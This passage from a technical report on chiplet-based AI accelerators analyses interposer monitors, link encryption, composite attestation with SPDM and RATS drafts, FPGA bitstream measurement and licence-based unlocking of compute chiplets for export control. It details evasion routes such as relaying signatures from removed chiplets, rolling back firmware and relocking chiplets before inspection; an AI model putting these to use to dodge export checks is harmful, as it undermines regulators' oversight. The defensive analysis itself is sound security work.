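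Another checker sits beside the memory controllers. Some coherence protocols broadcast each memory request to every chiplet, which lets each one see what the others are working on. The checker withholds the broadcast from chiplets that aren't allowed to access that memory and sends a suitable reply on the network instead. This takes extra time but reduces traffic, and some combinations of programs ran faster with the checkers.

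The checkers reduced performance by about 4% on average in a simulated 64-core RISC-V system running single-core programs from SPEC 2006, an older set of general-purpose processor tests. Programs that found most of their data in nearby caches lost very little performance, while those with heavy coherence traffic slowed down more. The average may therefore be a poor guide to the slowdown in an AI accelerator, which moves large amounts of data between compute and memory but may keep few coherent copies.

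The review also reports that a secured active interposer can reduce a system's total silicon by 18.5%. This figure comes from a physical design study of a 64-core RISC-V system, whose designers saved silicon by moving the network and the voltage regulators from the chiplets into the interposer. The security circuits themselves add area. The secured system also used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one with a passive interposer. The 2020 study found an increase in power because its unsecured system already had an active interposer, so its comparison better isolates the effect of adding security.

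Williams and colleagues' conclusion that their defences stop all the threats they identify seems too strong, because a chiplet that only times delays on the shared network sends no forbidden request for a checker to block. Nabeel and colleagues suggest adding sensors to a future interposer to track each chiplet's power use and catch less visible attacks. Such sensors could also help a verifier detect a compute chiplet that firmware had left off the list of parts, because the chiplet would draw power when it worked.

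### Whether the design would suit an accelerator

The main economic argument for the interposer is that it doesn't need an advanced factory. F could buy fast chiplets from companies it doesn't trust and have only the interposer made in a trusted factory with an older process. In the design that Williams and colleagues describe, circuits take up only 2.68% of the interposer's usable area, which limits the number of interposers lost to manufacturing defects. Nabeel and colleagues suggest that a company could put all the logic on a small chip and embed it in the package like one of Intel's silicon bridges, so the approach might work even in a package without a full interposer.

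Nabeel and colleagues require trusted assembly as well as a trusted interposer factory, because a dishonest packager could replace the interposer or add connections between chiplets that bypass it. In the invented package, a verifier would have to trust both D and E, and E is one of the companies it most wants to check. The parties may also disagree about which factory to trust. A US official might accept a domestic factory that a foreign government would suspect.

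Bandwidth is a bigger technical obstacle. The longest delay in the 2020 design was 9.83 nanoseconds, which allows about 102 million cycles a second. If a monitor checks one request per cycle and each request moves 64 bytes, it can handle 6.5 gigabytes a second. One HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second, so F would need about 126 monitors per stack, or more than 750 for all six. A design built for speed would need fewer, but nobody has shown one working at the bandwidth of an AI accelerator.

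F would also have to change its package's wiring. In the invented package, each of A's compute chiplets would normally connect directly to its memory stacks through plain wires in the interposer. To check memory requests, D would have to add logic to these connections, which are the fastest and densest in the package. F could instead monitor only the traffic between compute chiplets or to B's input/output chiplet, but the memory would then remain outside the interposer's control.

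Williams and colleagues list secure start-up and adaptation to standards such as UCIe as future work. The 2020 prototype used a simple Arm bus, while UCIe chiplets are designed to connect to other UCIe interfaces. The interposer would therefore need its own UCIe circuits for every link it monitors, and these would have to run fast enough for chiplets made on a much newer process.

The design also assumes a trusted operator. Nabeel and colleagues exclude attacks by users with physical access, and a trusted outside unit loads the programs and collects the results. This assumption is reasonable for a government agency running its own computers, one of the uses they have in mind. It fits export control poorly, because the owner the official wants to check would run the machine.

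### Encrypting the links between dies

Encryption can protect a link even if the wiring isn't trustworthy. The UCIe Consortium's tutorial warns that opening a package exposes the connections between dies while the dies themselves stay covered. Arm therefore recommends encrypted links for protected data. For control messages, it also recommends proof of origin and replay protection, so that an attacker can't record an order to lower a security setting and resend it later.

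Bhatnagar and colleagues also count scrambling among UCIe's defences. Scrambling mixes up the bits on a link and makes probing harder, but it is much weaker than encryption if the pattern is public, because anyone can then reverse it. But encryption doesn't stop the chiplet at the other end from misusing the data, and C's memory stacks may have no circuits for it. A compute chiplet can encrypt data before storing it in such a stack, though the addresses and timing of requests would remain visible on the wires.

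Bhatnagar and colleagues do not say how much area, power or delay link encryption adds. Ewert and colleagues report low overheads for their firewall, but it does not encrypt a full-speed data link, so those figures are not a good guide.

AES, the encryption standard that UCIe uses, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a circuit that completes one block per cycle at 1 gigahertz handles 16 gigabytes a second. By this rough calculation, a small UCIe link carrying 256 gigabits, or 32 gigabytes, a second in each direction would need two such circuits for each direction at each end. Das Sharma gives a density of 1.35 terabytes a second per square millimetre for a dense UCIe connection, which would take about 84 circuits per square millimetre to encrypt. Encrypting only management and control messages would take far fewer circuits, but would leave the customer's data exposed to anyone who can tap the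 wiring.

Encryption also conflicts with monitoring in the interposer. If two of A's chiplets encrypt their messages end to end, including the addresses, the interposer can't check those addresses against its policies. F could have the interposer decrypt each message, inspect it and encrypt it again, but this would double the encryption work and add delay. The interposer would also need the keys to every link, so the encryption would no longer protect the data from a dishonest D.

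## Combining several vendors' evidence into one attestation

In F's package, four of A's chiplets and one of B's can sign evidence, but the memory stacks and the passive interposer cannot. A customer or official still wants one answer about the whole package. A composite attestation collects the signed statements from the parts and adds a description of how they fit together. Published standards cover the individual signatures, but the rules for tying them to one package are still in draft.

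### From a nonce to a verdict

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has named the roles in this process. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call any device that produces evidence about itself an attester. The verifier judges this evidence and issues a result for the relying party, which acts on it. The relying party could be a customer's server that releases the key to an encrypted AI model only if the check succeeds.

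RFC 9334 also covers composite devices, which contain several attesters. One of these, the lead attester, collects the others' evidence, adds its own evidence about the device's layout, and sends everything to the verifier. RFC 9334 gives the example of a large network router in which only the card in the main slot can communicate with the verifier. In F's package, B's input/output chiplet would be the natural lead attester.

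B's chiplet can question each compute chiplet with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a set of messages from the industry association DMTF. In version 1.2.2, which DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) defines, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, capabilities and cryptographic algorithms (GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS).
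2. B's chiplet asks for short hashes of the compute chiplet's certificates and fetches any certificates it does not already have (GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE).
3. It sends a nonce, and the compute chiplet signs a reply to prove that it holds the private key (CHALLENGE).
4. It asks for signed measurements of the firmware and configuration (GET_MEASUREMENTS).
5. If the two sides also want an encrypted connection, they agree on session keys (KEY_EXCHANGE, FINISH).

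The signatures cover a record of the exchange as well as the nonce, so the signature check fails if somebody tampers with the first step to force a weaker algorithm. SPDM can also split long messages, which helps with large post-quantum signatures. But each exchange involves only two parties, so B's chiplet has to repeat it with each of the four compute chiplets.

The composite attestation combines these exchanges. In simplified form, with *n* for the verifier's nonce:

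1. A customer's server requests a check, and the verifier sends *n* to B's chiplet.
2. B's chiplet runs SPDM with each compute chiplet, using *n* instead of a nonce of its own. Otherwise the outside verifier could not tell whether the replies were fresh.
3. Compute chiplet *i* returns its evidence *Eᵢ*, which consists of its measurement *mᵢ*, its certificate and the signature Sign(*aᵢ*, *n* ‖ *mᵢ*), where *aᵢ* is its private key.
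4. B's chiplet adds its own measurement *m_B* and a layout *L*, which records which chiplet answered on which link. With its private key *b*, it computes Sign(*b*, *n* ‖ *m_B* ‖ *L* ‖ H(*E₁* ‖ *E₂* ‖ *E₃* ‖ *E₄*)).
5. The verifier checks all five signatures, follows the certificates back to A and B, and compares each measurement with the supplier's reference values.
6. It compares *L* with F's signed list of parts.
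7. It sends the result to the customer's server, which decides whether to release the model's key.

Suppose A3 runs firmware that A no longer accepts. All five signatures are still valid, but A3's measurement fails in step 5. The result can identify A3 as the problem, so the customer can refuse the package or wait for an update.

The package could also store the signed result and present it to several relying parties. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a passport. An export official could then check a short result without handling firmware measurements. But the result describes the package only at the time its evidence was checked, so the official would have to set a maximum age for the result.

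### What accelerators attest today

The Trusted Computing Group reports that new accelerators support SPDM. A customer's protected virtual machine can use it to encrypt its traffic with the accelerator so that the host's operating system cannot read it. An IETF draft (2026) would define a common evidence format for devices assigned to such virtual machines.

dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) names NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and Google's TPU v5p among the leading accelerators with a hardware root of trust. A Hopper GPU signs its measurements, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver. These values identify software, so they do not show which memory stacks sit beside the compute die.

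The CHIPS Alliance lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founders of Caliptra, but this does not show that any accelerator on sale contains it.

In a chip that contains Caliptra, Caliptra measures its own firmware, but a separate root of trust, which starts at the same time, has to send it the chip's other measurements. Caliptra stores and signs these, so its signature proves only that it received them, not that they are accurate.

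The measurements should include configuration as well as code. The CHIPS Alliance cites debug settings that let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data. If A also measured the setting that disables arithmetic units, a verifier could see whether a chiplet was running at reduced speed. Caliptra can also sign on behalf of an SPDM program running elsewhere on the same chip, so A would not need to give that program its own key.

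A signature identifies only the die that holds the key. Evidence about a neighbouring die or memory stack exists only if the designer has included something to measure it. This is less of a problem for a company that designs the whole processor. NVIDIA can vouch for both compute dies in a B200 because it designed them and the link between them, but F needs evidence from each supplier.

### The evidence for each part of F's package

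| Part | Signing key | Endorser | Reference value | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplets A1–A4 | One per chiplet | A | Hashes of A's accepted firmware | Whether all four are in this package |
| Input/output chiplet B1 | Its own | B | Hashes of B's accepted firmware | Whether it reported every chiplet it can reach |
| Six HBM stacks | None | C, through a signed shipping list | Models and serial numbers | Whether each stack is the one that its serial number names |
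| Interposer | None | D, through a signed shipping list | Design version | Whether anyone altered the wiring |
| Assembly | E's company key, on the assembly record | F, which approved E | F's order | Whether E's record is true |
| Whole package | F's company key, on the list of parts | F | Four compute chiplets, one input/output chiplet, six stacks | Whether the package holds other dies |

The verifier needs a way to collect the reference values and endorsements from all these companies. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a common file format for both. Ideally, the company that knows a component best supplies its values, so A would sign a file about its compute chiplets and B would sign one about its input/output chiplet. The draft reached version 12 in November 2026 and was in the working group's last call for comments, which precedes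 the IETF's wider review.

The format can also carry facts that a device doesn't report about itself, such as test or certification results. A vendor could use it to endorse each chiplet model's computing rate, area and manufacturing process, which a verifier needs for an export classification. The verifier could then add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chiplets it had tied to the package.

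The total is only a lower bound, because the package could contain an unlisted chiplet that signs nothing and so isn't counted. The attestation can therefore show that F declared too little, but showing that a package stays below an export threshold requires outside evidence, such as an X-ray.

### Why the verifier should judge components separately

Suppose a package has four components with different firmware, and a verifier accepts five versions of each. If the package reports one combined hash, the verifier needs a list of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 acceptable values. If it reports the components separately, the verifier needs only 4 × 5 = 20. When one supplier releases a sixth version, the combined list grows by 125 values and the separate list by one. F's four compute chiplets all use the same firmware, so one set of five values would cover them.

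*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) cites this reduction as a reason to report components separately even when the main component could read all the others' firmware itself. Separate reporting also helps after a failure, because when a combined hash matches nothing on the list, F cannot tell which supplier to call.

The manifest format also allows a minimum security version, which shortens the list further because one rule accepts every later release. But this means accepting releases that don't exist yet and trusting their maker to number them honestly.

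Some firmware versions are safe separately but not together. For example, version 5 of A's firmware might rely on a fix in version 3 of B's. Separate checks would accept A's version 5 with B's version 2, so the verifier's policy needs a rule rejecting that pair. The format supports such a rule because an endorsement can depend on conditions about several components. F would have to find the bad pairs by testing, because neither A nor B is likely to test every version of the other's firmware.

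### Valid signatures from different packages

Good keys and approved firmware don't prove that the signatures came from one package. Suppose an owner in Malaysia has a workshop remove A3 and A4 and mount them on a board in another country. The workshop connects a small relay device to the empty links. When B's chiplet sends the nonce, the relay forwards it over the internet, and A3 and A4 sign it with their own keys. The verifier receives five valid signatures and a layout that shows A3 and A4 on their usual links.

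Combining evidence from several chiplets raises a binding problem. Birkholz and colleagues warn in RFC 9334 that evidence must be securely tied to the environment it describes, or a verifier could accept claims that came from a different, more trustworthy device. They do not specify how to do this for a package of chiplets. In their March 2026 draft, Richardson and colleagues mark the binding between separately signed pieces of evidence as "unspecified" and leave open whether anyone signs the collection as a whole. The draft's security section contains only a placeholder.

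A signed assembly manifest is the simplest partial solution. After the checks at assembly, F would sign a statement that package 17 contains A1 to A4, B1, six listed memory stacks and a specific interposer. The file format from Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues lets an integrator state which components make up a device. The format can identify components by model or individually, and F needs individual identities to detect that a chiplet has been swapped for another of the same model.

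The manifest also prevents B's chiplet from using a good reply from a chiplet in another package, because that other chiplet would not be on the list. The manifest does not prevent the relay, since A3 and A4 are still the chiplets that F listed. It relies on E to keep honest records, and it describes where the parts were on the day F signed it.

F could also pair the chiplets at assembly by having each one create a second key for use only in package 17. F would sign a certificate for each new key, tying it to the package. The certificate request must prove which chiplet made the key, or E could submit a key of its own. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for that year's Open Compute Project summit describes a suitable request, which ties a new key pair to the device's existing identity and measured state. Engineers from Google and AMD were to present it there.

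Such requests are intended to let data-centre operators and their tenants add their own certificates to hardware. Companies can already send the requests as vendor-defined SPDM messages, and the organisers expect SPDM 1.5 to include them. F would use them for a new purpose but would not need new cryptography.

Paired chiplets can test each other's keys whenever the package starts and stay disabled if a partner is missing, which would make stolen chiplets harder to reuse. But the owner could relay these tests too, in both directions, so A3 and A4 would still receive replies from their old partners. Pairing also works only if the right dies were present when F created the keys, nobody extracts a key later, and a workshop cannot run the pairing procedure itself.

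Of the three checks, only the one over the physical links addresses the relay directly. B's chiplet sends a challenge over its direct connection to A3 and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the device that answered is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If B's chiplet accepts only replies that arrive within 50 nanoseconds, A3 can be no more than 7.5 metres away. A relay over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre would add about 10 milliseconds, which is 200,000 times the limit.

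But timing cannot show that A3 is in the package. To limit the distance to 5 centimetres, B's chiplet would have to receive the reply within 0.33 nanoseconds, which is less than one cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock. The owner could still mount A3 on another board in the same rack. The wiring-delay measurements that researchers have proposed for assembly would be more specific because a new connection should change the delays, but heat and ageing would change them too.

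A link check also depends on the chiplet that does the timing to report it accurately. If B's firmware reports a false time, the verifier has no independent measurement to compare it with. Richardson and colleagues list a trusted hardware path as a possible relation between attesters, but have not yet defined it.

F would do best to combine a manifest with timing checks. The manifest gives the verifier the identities to expect, and the timing checks make it much harder to answer on behalf of a chiplet that has been removed from the building. Pairing adds less for the verifier, but it would deter theft because a stolen chiplet would need constant help from its old package.

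### When the lead chiplet leaves something out

Signatures protect the compute chiplets' evidence from alteration by B's chiplet, but B's chiplet could still misreport parts that cannot sign, such as memory stacks. If it reads a memory stack's serial number, the verifier has to trust B to report the number correctly. The verifier can avoid relying on B for this if a compute chiplet reads the number instead and includes it in its signed evidence.

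Richardson and colleagues also describe designs in which the lead attester runs its own verifier and forwards the results instead of the original evidence. This would let F send short messages and keep A's measurements inside the package. But a false "A3 passed" from B's chiplet would carry B's signature and nothing from A3, so the outside verifier could not detect it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the lead attester include evidence about its internal verifier. This would reveal altered verifier software, but not a flaw that B had built in and approved.

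Omission is harder to deal with than alteration. If B's chiplet drops A3's reply, the verifier can see from F's manifest that a chiplet is missing, but not why. Richardson and colleagues compare this with a car that has only three wheels, which is unsound even if each wheel is fine. An extra wheel may be acceptable if it is in the spare holder. But the verifier sees an extra compute chiplet only if B's chiplet reports it.

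If F hides two of the four compute chiplets, the manifest and the layout can both list two and still match. To help detect this, every chiplet could sign a list of the neighbours on its own links. A1's firmware might then report a connection to A3 that B's chiplet had left out. F would need A's cooperation as well as B's to hide the extra chiplets, unless it could connect them in a way that A1 and A2 could not detect. A would have to add the signing function to its firmware, and C's memory connections would need a separate check.

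A verifier should also appraise B's firmware before it relies on B's layout. The manifest format lets F declare such a dependency, and the verifier must then appraise B's chiplet before it makes a final judgement on the parts that depend on it.

### Suppliers with different policies

A single verifier might not have all the information it needs to judge F's package. A may want to keep its reference values or its rules for accepting firmware private, and B may use a different evidence format. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to divide the work among several verifiers. The IETF's attestation working group has adopted the draft, but it is still at an early stage.

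A lead verifier can receive the whole attestation, send each part to its supplier's verifier, and combine the results. The lead verifier is a server outside the package, unlike the lead attester, which is a chiplet inside it. Alternatively, the verifiers can form a chain, each passing the complete evidence to the next. The first arrangement suits F better, because A and B may be competitors and the chain would show each of them the other's evidence.

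Suppose A finds a flaw in version 4 of its firmware and stops accepting it immediately, but F wants to keep accepting it for 30 days because version 5 makes some packages crash. A's verifier rejects chiplets running version 4, while F's policy allows them. Deshpande and colleagues let the lead verifier's policy affect the overall verdict, so whoever runs the lead verifier can settle the disagreement. The combined result should still show A's rejection, so that a bank and a research laboratory can each decide whether to accept the risk.

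*Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the results of verifiers that behave inconsistently. This could help when several verifiers can judge the same evidence. It would help less in F's package if only A has the reference values for A's firmware, because there would be no second result to combine with A's.

During an update, the verifier can also end up with one supplier's new file and another's old one. The manifest format lets F issue a list that activates A's and B's new files together. If one file is missing, the verifier must reject the whole list so that it does not check the package against only part of a new release.

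Every additional verifier can fail or go offline. If the lead verifier, A's verifier and B's verifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are working at once about 99.7% of the time. F's customers could then be without attestation for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for one verifier. The verifiers also have to agree on whose nonce to use. They can all use one from the lead verifier, or each can use its own, which requires a separate way to prove that the combined results are fresh.

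Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure for trust, because it could approve a bad package or combine the results wrongly. They recommend secure key storage and auditable operation. Signed answers from A and B offer some protection if the customer receives them along with the verdict, since the lead verifier can't turn A's signed rejection into an approval. It could still leave the rejection out, so the customer needs to know to expect an answer from A.

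### Secret firmware

A measurement shows that a chiplet runs a certain file, but not what the file does. If A keeps its firmware secret, a matching hash means only that A approved the file. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash becomes meaningful when it is tied to something like an audit. One trusted auditor could examine A's firmware for all of A's customers and sign a statement about the hash. Publishing the firmware would let more people examine it, but A may keep it secret to protect its designs.

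A could also enter every release in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A could then not secretly give one customer a special version, though the log would not prove that anyone had inspected the firmware. The CHIPS Alliance's programme includes a proposal to log and measure the modules of a server's management firmware separately. It calls these modules "packages", but they are unrelated to chip packages. If A adopted this method, an auditor could check the module that reports the number of active arithmetic units while A kept the other modules private.

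The evidence can reveal more than its owner wants. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) considers malicious verifiers that use attestation to extract sensitive measurements, permanent identifiers or information about vendors. In F's case, B could learn which firmware A's customers use and how quickly they update it. Deshpande and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive evidence so that only the intended verifier can read it. A's chiplets could encrypt their measurements for A's verifier, and B's chiplet could still forward the encrypted measurements and include their hash in its own signature.

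This protects A's secrets but leaves the customer dependent on A's verdict. A commercial buyer may accept that because it already trusts A to make the chip. A government that suspects A of cooperating with a rival state has much less reason to accept it. The Trusted Computing Group similarly warns that unexplained hashes offer no meaningful assurance when a state can force a cloud provider to install compromised software. A government that distrusts A would need to inspect the firmware itself or appoint an auditor that both sides trust.

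## Keeping the attestation valid when the package changes

Even a trusted verdict describes the package only at the time of the check. Afterwards, the owner may update the firmware, pay for an extra function, load a new circuit into programmable logic or have a broken part replaced. Some of these changes leave every key and chiplet in place, so a verifier that checks only identities would miss them. Others are routine maintenance, and an overly strict check would reject an honest owner's package.

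### Six kinds of change

The table sets out rules that would suit F's package.

| Change | What the attestation must record | Does the identity stay the same? | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | New measurement and version | Yes, though keys tied to the firmware change | The chiplet's vendor, and F for the combination |
| Function enabled by fuse or licence | Which units are active, and how often this has changed | Yes | The vendor, and the export authority if the classification changes |
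| New programmable-logic configuration | Hash of every configuration loaded, in order | Yes | The circuit's designer and the package's operator |
| Division among users | Each user's share, and the package it belongs to | Yes for the package; each share needs a temporary key | The operator |
| Faulty die disabled | Which die, and whether anyone can re-enable it | Yes | F |
| Part replaced by rework | Old part, new part and who did the work | Yes for the remaining dies; the package needs a new manifest | F, and the export authority if a licence covers the package |

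Firmware updates are the most frequent of these changes, and they involve several companies. Meunier and Narayana (2025), in *Integrated Modular Firmware Solutions*, point out that each chiplet may have its own boot sequence and security enclave, and that chip suppliers, cloud companies and others all contribute to the final design. F has to test the combination anyway, so it should publish the new reference values before owners install an update. Otherwise, correctly updated packages will fail their checks.

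Dividing a package among users can make one large accelerator look like several small ones. Suppose an operator gives each of four customers one compute chiplet from F's package. Each share has a TPP of 1,280, below every export threshold. If the attestation for a share looked like the attestation for a complete device, an owner could present the package as four unrestricted accelerators. The signed statement therefore has to identify both the share and the package, for example "share 2 of 4, package 17". A customer needs this statement to confirm what they are renting, but an export official can ignore the division because the package's total TPP is still 5,120.

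The verifier needs to know whether a disabled die is still in the package. If A3 fails and the operator turns it off, the package's TPP falls to 3,840, which is below the 4,800 limit. A3's root of trust may still work even if its arithmetic units do not, in which case A3 can keep signing a statement that it is disabled. If A3 is completely dead, the verifier receives no reply, just as it would if somebody had removed A3 and sold it. F would then need an X-ray or an inspection before approving the change. If firmware can turn A3 back on, the verifier should continue to count A3's full computing rate.

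### Measuring programmable logic

The example package has no programmable logic, so suppose B adds a small programmable region to its input/output chiplet. *T-Edge* (2024) explains that a file called a bitstream contains the settings for all the components in such a region. An embedded processor loads the bitstream from storage or through a connection such as JTAG, a standard test port. The processor can also change the circuits while the chip is running (partial reconfiguration).

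*SACHa* (2019) argues that configurable hardware can be attacked in the same way as software, so a verifier has to check both. The two main ways to check the hardware are for the chip to hash the bitstream before loading it, as it does with firmware, or to read the configuration back from the running device.

According to *FERIVer* (2025), readback on AMD's Zynq-7000 chips works in small units called frames. Each frame has its own address, and a processor on the chip can read the frames in sequence. A verifier can compare them with the expected bitstream, masking out locations that should not count. But *GRACIDIT* (2026) notes that on the newer UltraScale+ chips, an encrypted bitstream disables readback. If B encrypts its circuit to keep it secret, B also gives up the most direct way to check what is running.

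A hash taken at start-up does not cover later changes, as a region with four frames shows:

1. At start-up, the chip loads frames *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and stores H(*a* ‖ *b* ‖ *c* ‖ *d*).
2. An hour later, the operator replaces frame *c* with *x*.
3. A verifier sends a new nonce, and the chip signs it together with the stored hash.

The signature is valid and the hash matches the reference value, but the running circuit is now *a*, *b*, *x*, *d*. Frame *x* in B's chiplet could contain a circuit that removes A3 and A4 from the layout B reports.

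One remedy is to read the frames back during operation. Work on checking configurable hardware "on the fly" goes back at least to *On-the-fly attestation of reconfigurable hardware* (Chaves Fernandes, Kuzmanov and Sousa, 2008). *A Novel FPGA Architecture and Protocol for the Self-attestation of Configurable Hardware* (Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, 2019) uses readback for self-attestation, and *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices* (Usama, Aman and Sikdar) proposes a lightweight run-time check for Trojans and other malicious modifications. The owner must not be able to modify the circuit that reads the frames, because a modified circuit could return a saved copy of the old ones.

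The other remedy is to add every load to a running record. The chip keeps a register *R* and updates it with the rule

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ *value*)

where *value* is the hash of the latest bitstream. The register stays the same length however many loads it covers. The verifier also needs the list of loads, from which it recomputes *R*. If somebody deletes or reorders an entry in the list, the result no longer matches.

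### A design that logs every load

*TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM* (Mao and Chang, 2025) presents a prototype that keeps such a record. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component with registers that follow the update rule above. In this design, the TPM is a program on the user's own server, which communicates with the FPGA over an encrypted connection.

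1. As the FPGA board starts, its unalterable start-up code begins a chain of measurements that covers the firmware, the operating systems and the circuit for a PUF. The results go into registers 0 to 7.
2. The user encrypts a bitstream and uploads it to the board.
3. The user's TPM sends a command to deploy it. A protected program on the board carries out the command and returns a hash of the bitstream.
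4. The TPM adds the deployment to register 8.
5. Each time the user runs the circuit, the TPM adds the input to register 9 and the output to register 10.

Register 8 is useful only if nobody can load a bitstream without the protected program. Mao and Chang therefore changed the board's management firmware so that the ordinary operating system can no longer use the processor's configuration port.

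The prototype was tested on a Zynq UltraScale+ chip with three neural-network accelerators of 372 to 2,172 kilobytes. The added circuits used 716 lookup tables, or 0.21% of those available. Updating a register took 82.0 milliseconds over the encrypted connection, compared with 38.7 without encryption. This delay hardly matters if the user loads a circuit once a day, but it would if the circuit changed many times a second.

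The design assumes a user who distrusts the cloud company. In export control the owner is the suspect, and an owner who ran the TPM program could write false values into its registers. Either the official would have to run the program, or F would have to put the registers in the package's root of trust. Mao and Chang also exclude physical attacks, so they don't claim to stop an owner with access to the board's test port. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) comes closer to the export case, because its attacker has physical access to the FPGA and controls all the software on the attached processor. The paper describes a prototype for existing cloud FPGAs and reports its performance with five accelerator designs.

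Another approach is to withhold the bitstream's decryption key until the check succeeds. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (Papalamprou, Fotos et al., 2025) describes a system, tested on two FPGA boards, in which a server verifies the attestation software and then the hash of the encrypted bitstream before sending the key. The paper reports an overhead of about 2% for using post-quantum instead of conventional cryptography in the same system, which excludes the overhead of attestation itself. On the larger board, loading the encryption circuit alone took about 3.8 seconds. A check before loading cannot detect a later partial reconfiguration unless every later load has to pass the same check.

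Approval can be specific to one device. In *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026), an FPGA accepts a bitstream only if it comes from the stated provider and is meant for that device. B could thus approve a circuit for package 17 without approving it for package 18. This check establishes who made the circuit, but not what it does. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen the bitstream for abnormalities before loading, without needing the source code. An operator could screen a customer's secret design this way, though this would give weaker assurance than matching it to a circuit that somebody had already examined.

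### Enabling a function by licence

Intel On Demand shows how a licence can change a chip that is already installed. It applies to Intel's conventional processors, not to AI accelerators. Box, in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, and the Linux kernel documentation describe the procedure:

1. The owner writes a key certificate to the processor's internal memory.
2. The owner adds an activation payload, a token for one particular feature.
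3. The hardware checks the token with the key and, if it is valid, updates the processor's configuration.
4. The feature becomes fully active after the owner turns the machine off and on again.

Software can then read a state certificate, which the Linux kernel documentation also describes, to find the processor's current licences. A meter certificate shows software how much the owner has used the licensed features. An accelerator could include similar information in its attestation. It would have to sign this information together with the verifier's nonce. Otherwise, an owner could hand over a certificate from before the latest purchase.

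A function that depends on a fuse is easier to verify if the fuse works in only one direction. If burning it turns a chiplet off permanently, F can declare the lower computing rate with confidence. If burning it turns a chiplet on, the burned fuse is lasting evidence of the change. A removable licence leaves no such trace unless the designer adds one.

### From two chiplets to four

Suppose F builds a package with four compute chiplets but locks A3 and A4. F declares a TPP of 2,560, and the authority accepts that the locked chiplets do not count, so the package falls under the less restrictive paragraph of the export rule. A year later the owner unlocks them, which raises the TPP to 5,120 and puts the package under the stricter paragraph.

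| Evidence | At export | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly manifest | A1–A4 | A1–A4 |
| Certificates | Valid | Valid |
| Firmware measurements | Approved version | Approved version |
| X-ray | Four compute chiplets | Four compute chiplets |
| Signed state of A3 and A4 | Locked | Active |
| Count of lock changes | 0 | 1 |
| A's register of licences | Two chiplets | Four chiplets |
| Measured rate, trillion operations a second | 160 | 320 |

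The first four rows don't change, so most of the checks that would catch a swapped or hidden die don't help here. The signed state is the most direct evidence, but it requires A3 and A4 to keep their roots of trust powered while their arithmetic units are locked. If F instead cuts the power to both chiplets, they cannot sign anything, and the verifier has to rely on B's chiplet to report that they are off.

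The package can add the lock settings to a register the same way it adds a bitstream. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) proposes this for accelerators in general, along with a vendor's list of acceptable register values. If the register starts at *R*₀, F's package would store *R*₁ = H(*R*₀ ‖ "two active") at export and *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ "four active") after the switch. The owner cannot feasibly find a value to add that would turn *R*₂ back into *R*₁.

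But registers of this kind normally return to *R*₀ when the machine restarts. The owner could run all four chiplets for eleven months, lock two of them again and restart the machine before the annual inspection. The register would then contain *R*₁, and the signed state and the speed test would also match the export declaration. The nonce doesn't help, because the reply is new and accurately describes the package on the day of the inspection.

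The owner can also hide the switch by installing old firmware. Suppose version 6 of A's firmware measures the lock settings but version 5 does not. The owner installs version 5, which still has a valid signature from A, and keeps all four chiplets active. If the verifier accepts version 5, the missing measurement does not make attestation fail.

Fuses can block both kinds of rollback. For firmware, A gives each release a security number, and the chiplet will not start a release whose number is lower than its count of burned fuses. When A fixes the missing measurement, it raises the number from 2 to 3 and the update burns a third fuse, after which version 5 no longer starts. The owner then cannot go back even if the new release makes the package crash, and a chip has a limited number of fuses, so A should raise the number only for serious flaws.

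To record unlocking, the chiplet can burn a fuse each time someone unlocks it and include the number of burned fuses in its signed reply. It must burn the fuse before it activates the arithmetic units, or an owner could cut the power in between and leave the activation unrecorded. After the owner locks A3 and A4 again, the count is still 1, so the official knows that the package has at some point exceeded its declared rate. The count does not show whether this lasted an hour or eleven months, but a usage meter could if the owner couldn't reset it.

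Records outside the package help because its owner cannot roll them back. Papalamprou and colleagues send the result of every check, pass or fail, to a blockchain, a shared ledger meant to resist later changes. A's register of licences is more useful here because it covers the months between checks. If the owner needs A's signature to unlock the chiplets, A would know about the change even if nobody inspected the package. The official would still depend on A to disclose it, and a stolen signing key or a flaw in the lock would let the owner bypass the register.

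An export authority could avoid most of these problems by counting every chiplet that anyone could later unlock. F would then declare 5,120 from the start, unless it disabled A3 and A4 permanently or left them out. F would lose the chance to sell upgrades, but the authority would no longer need to monitor the lock for years.

### Removing and reusing parts

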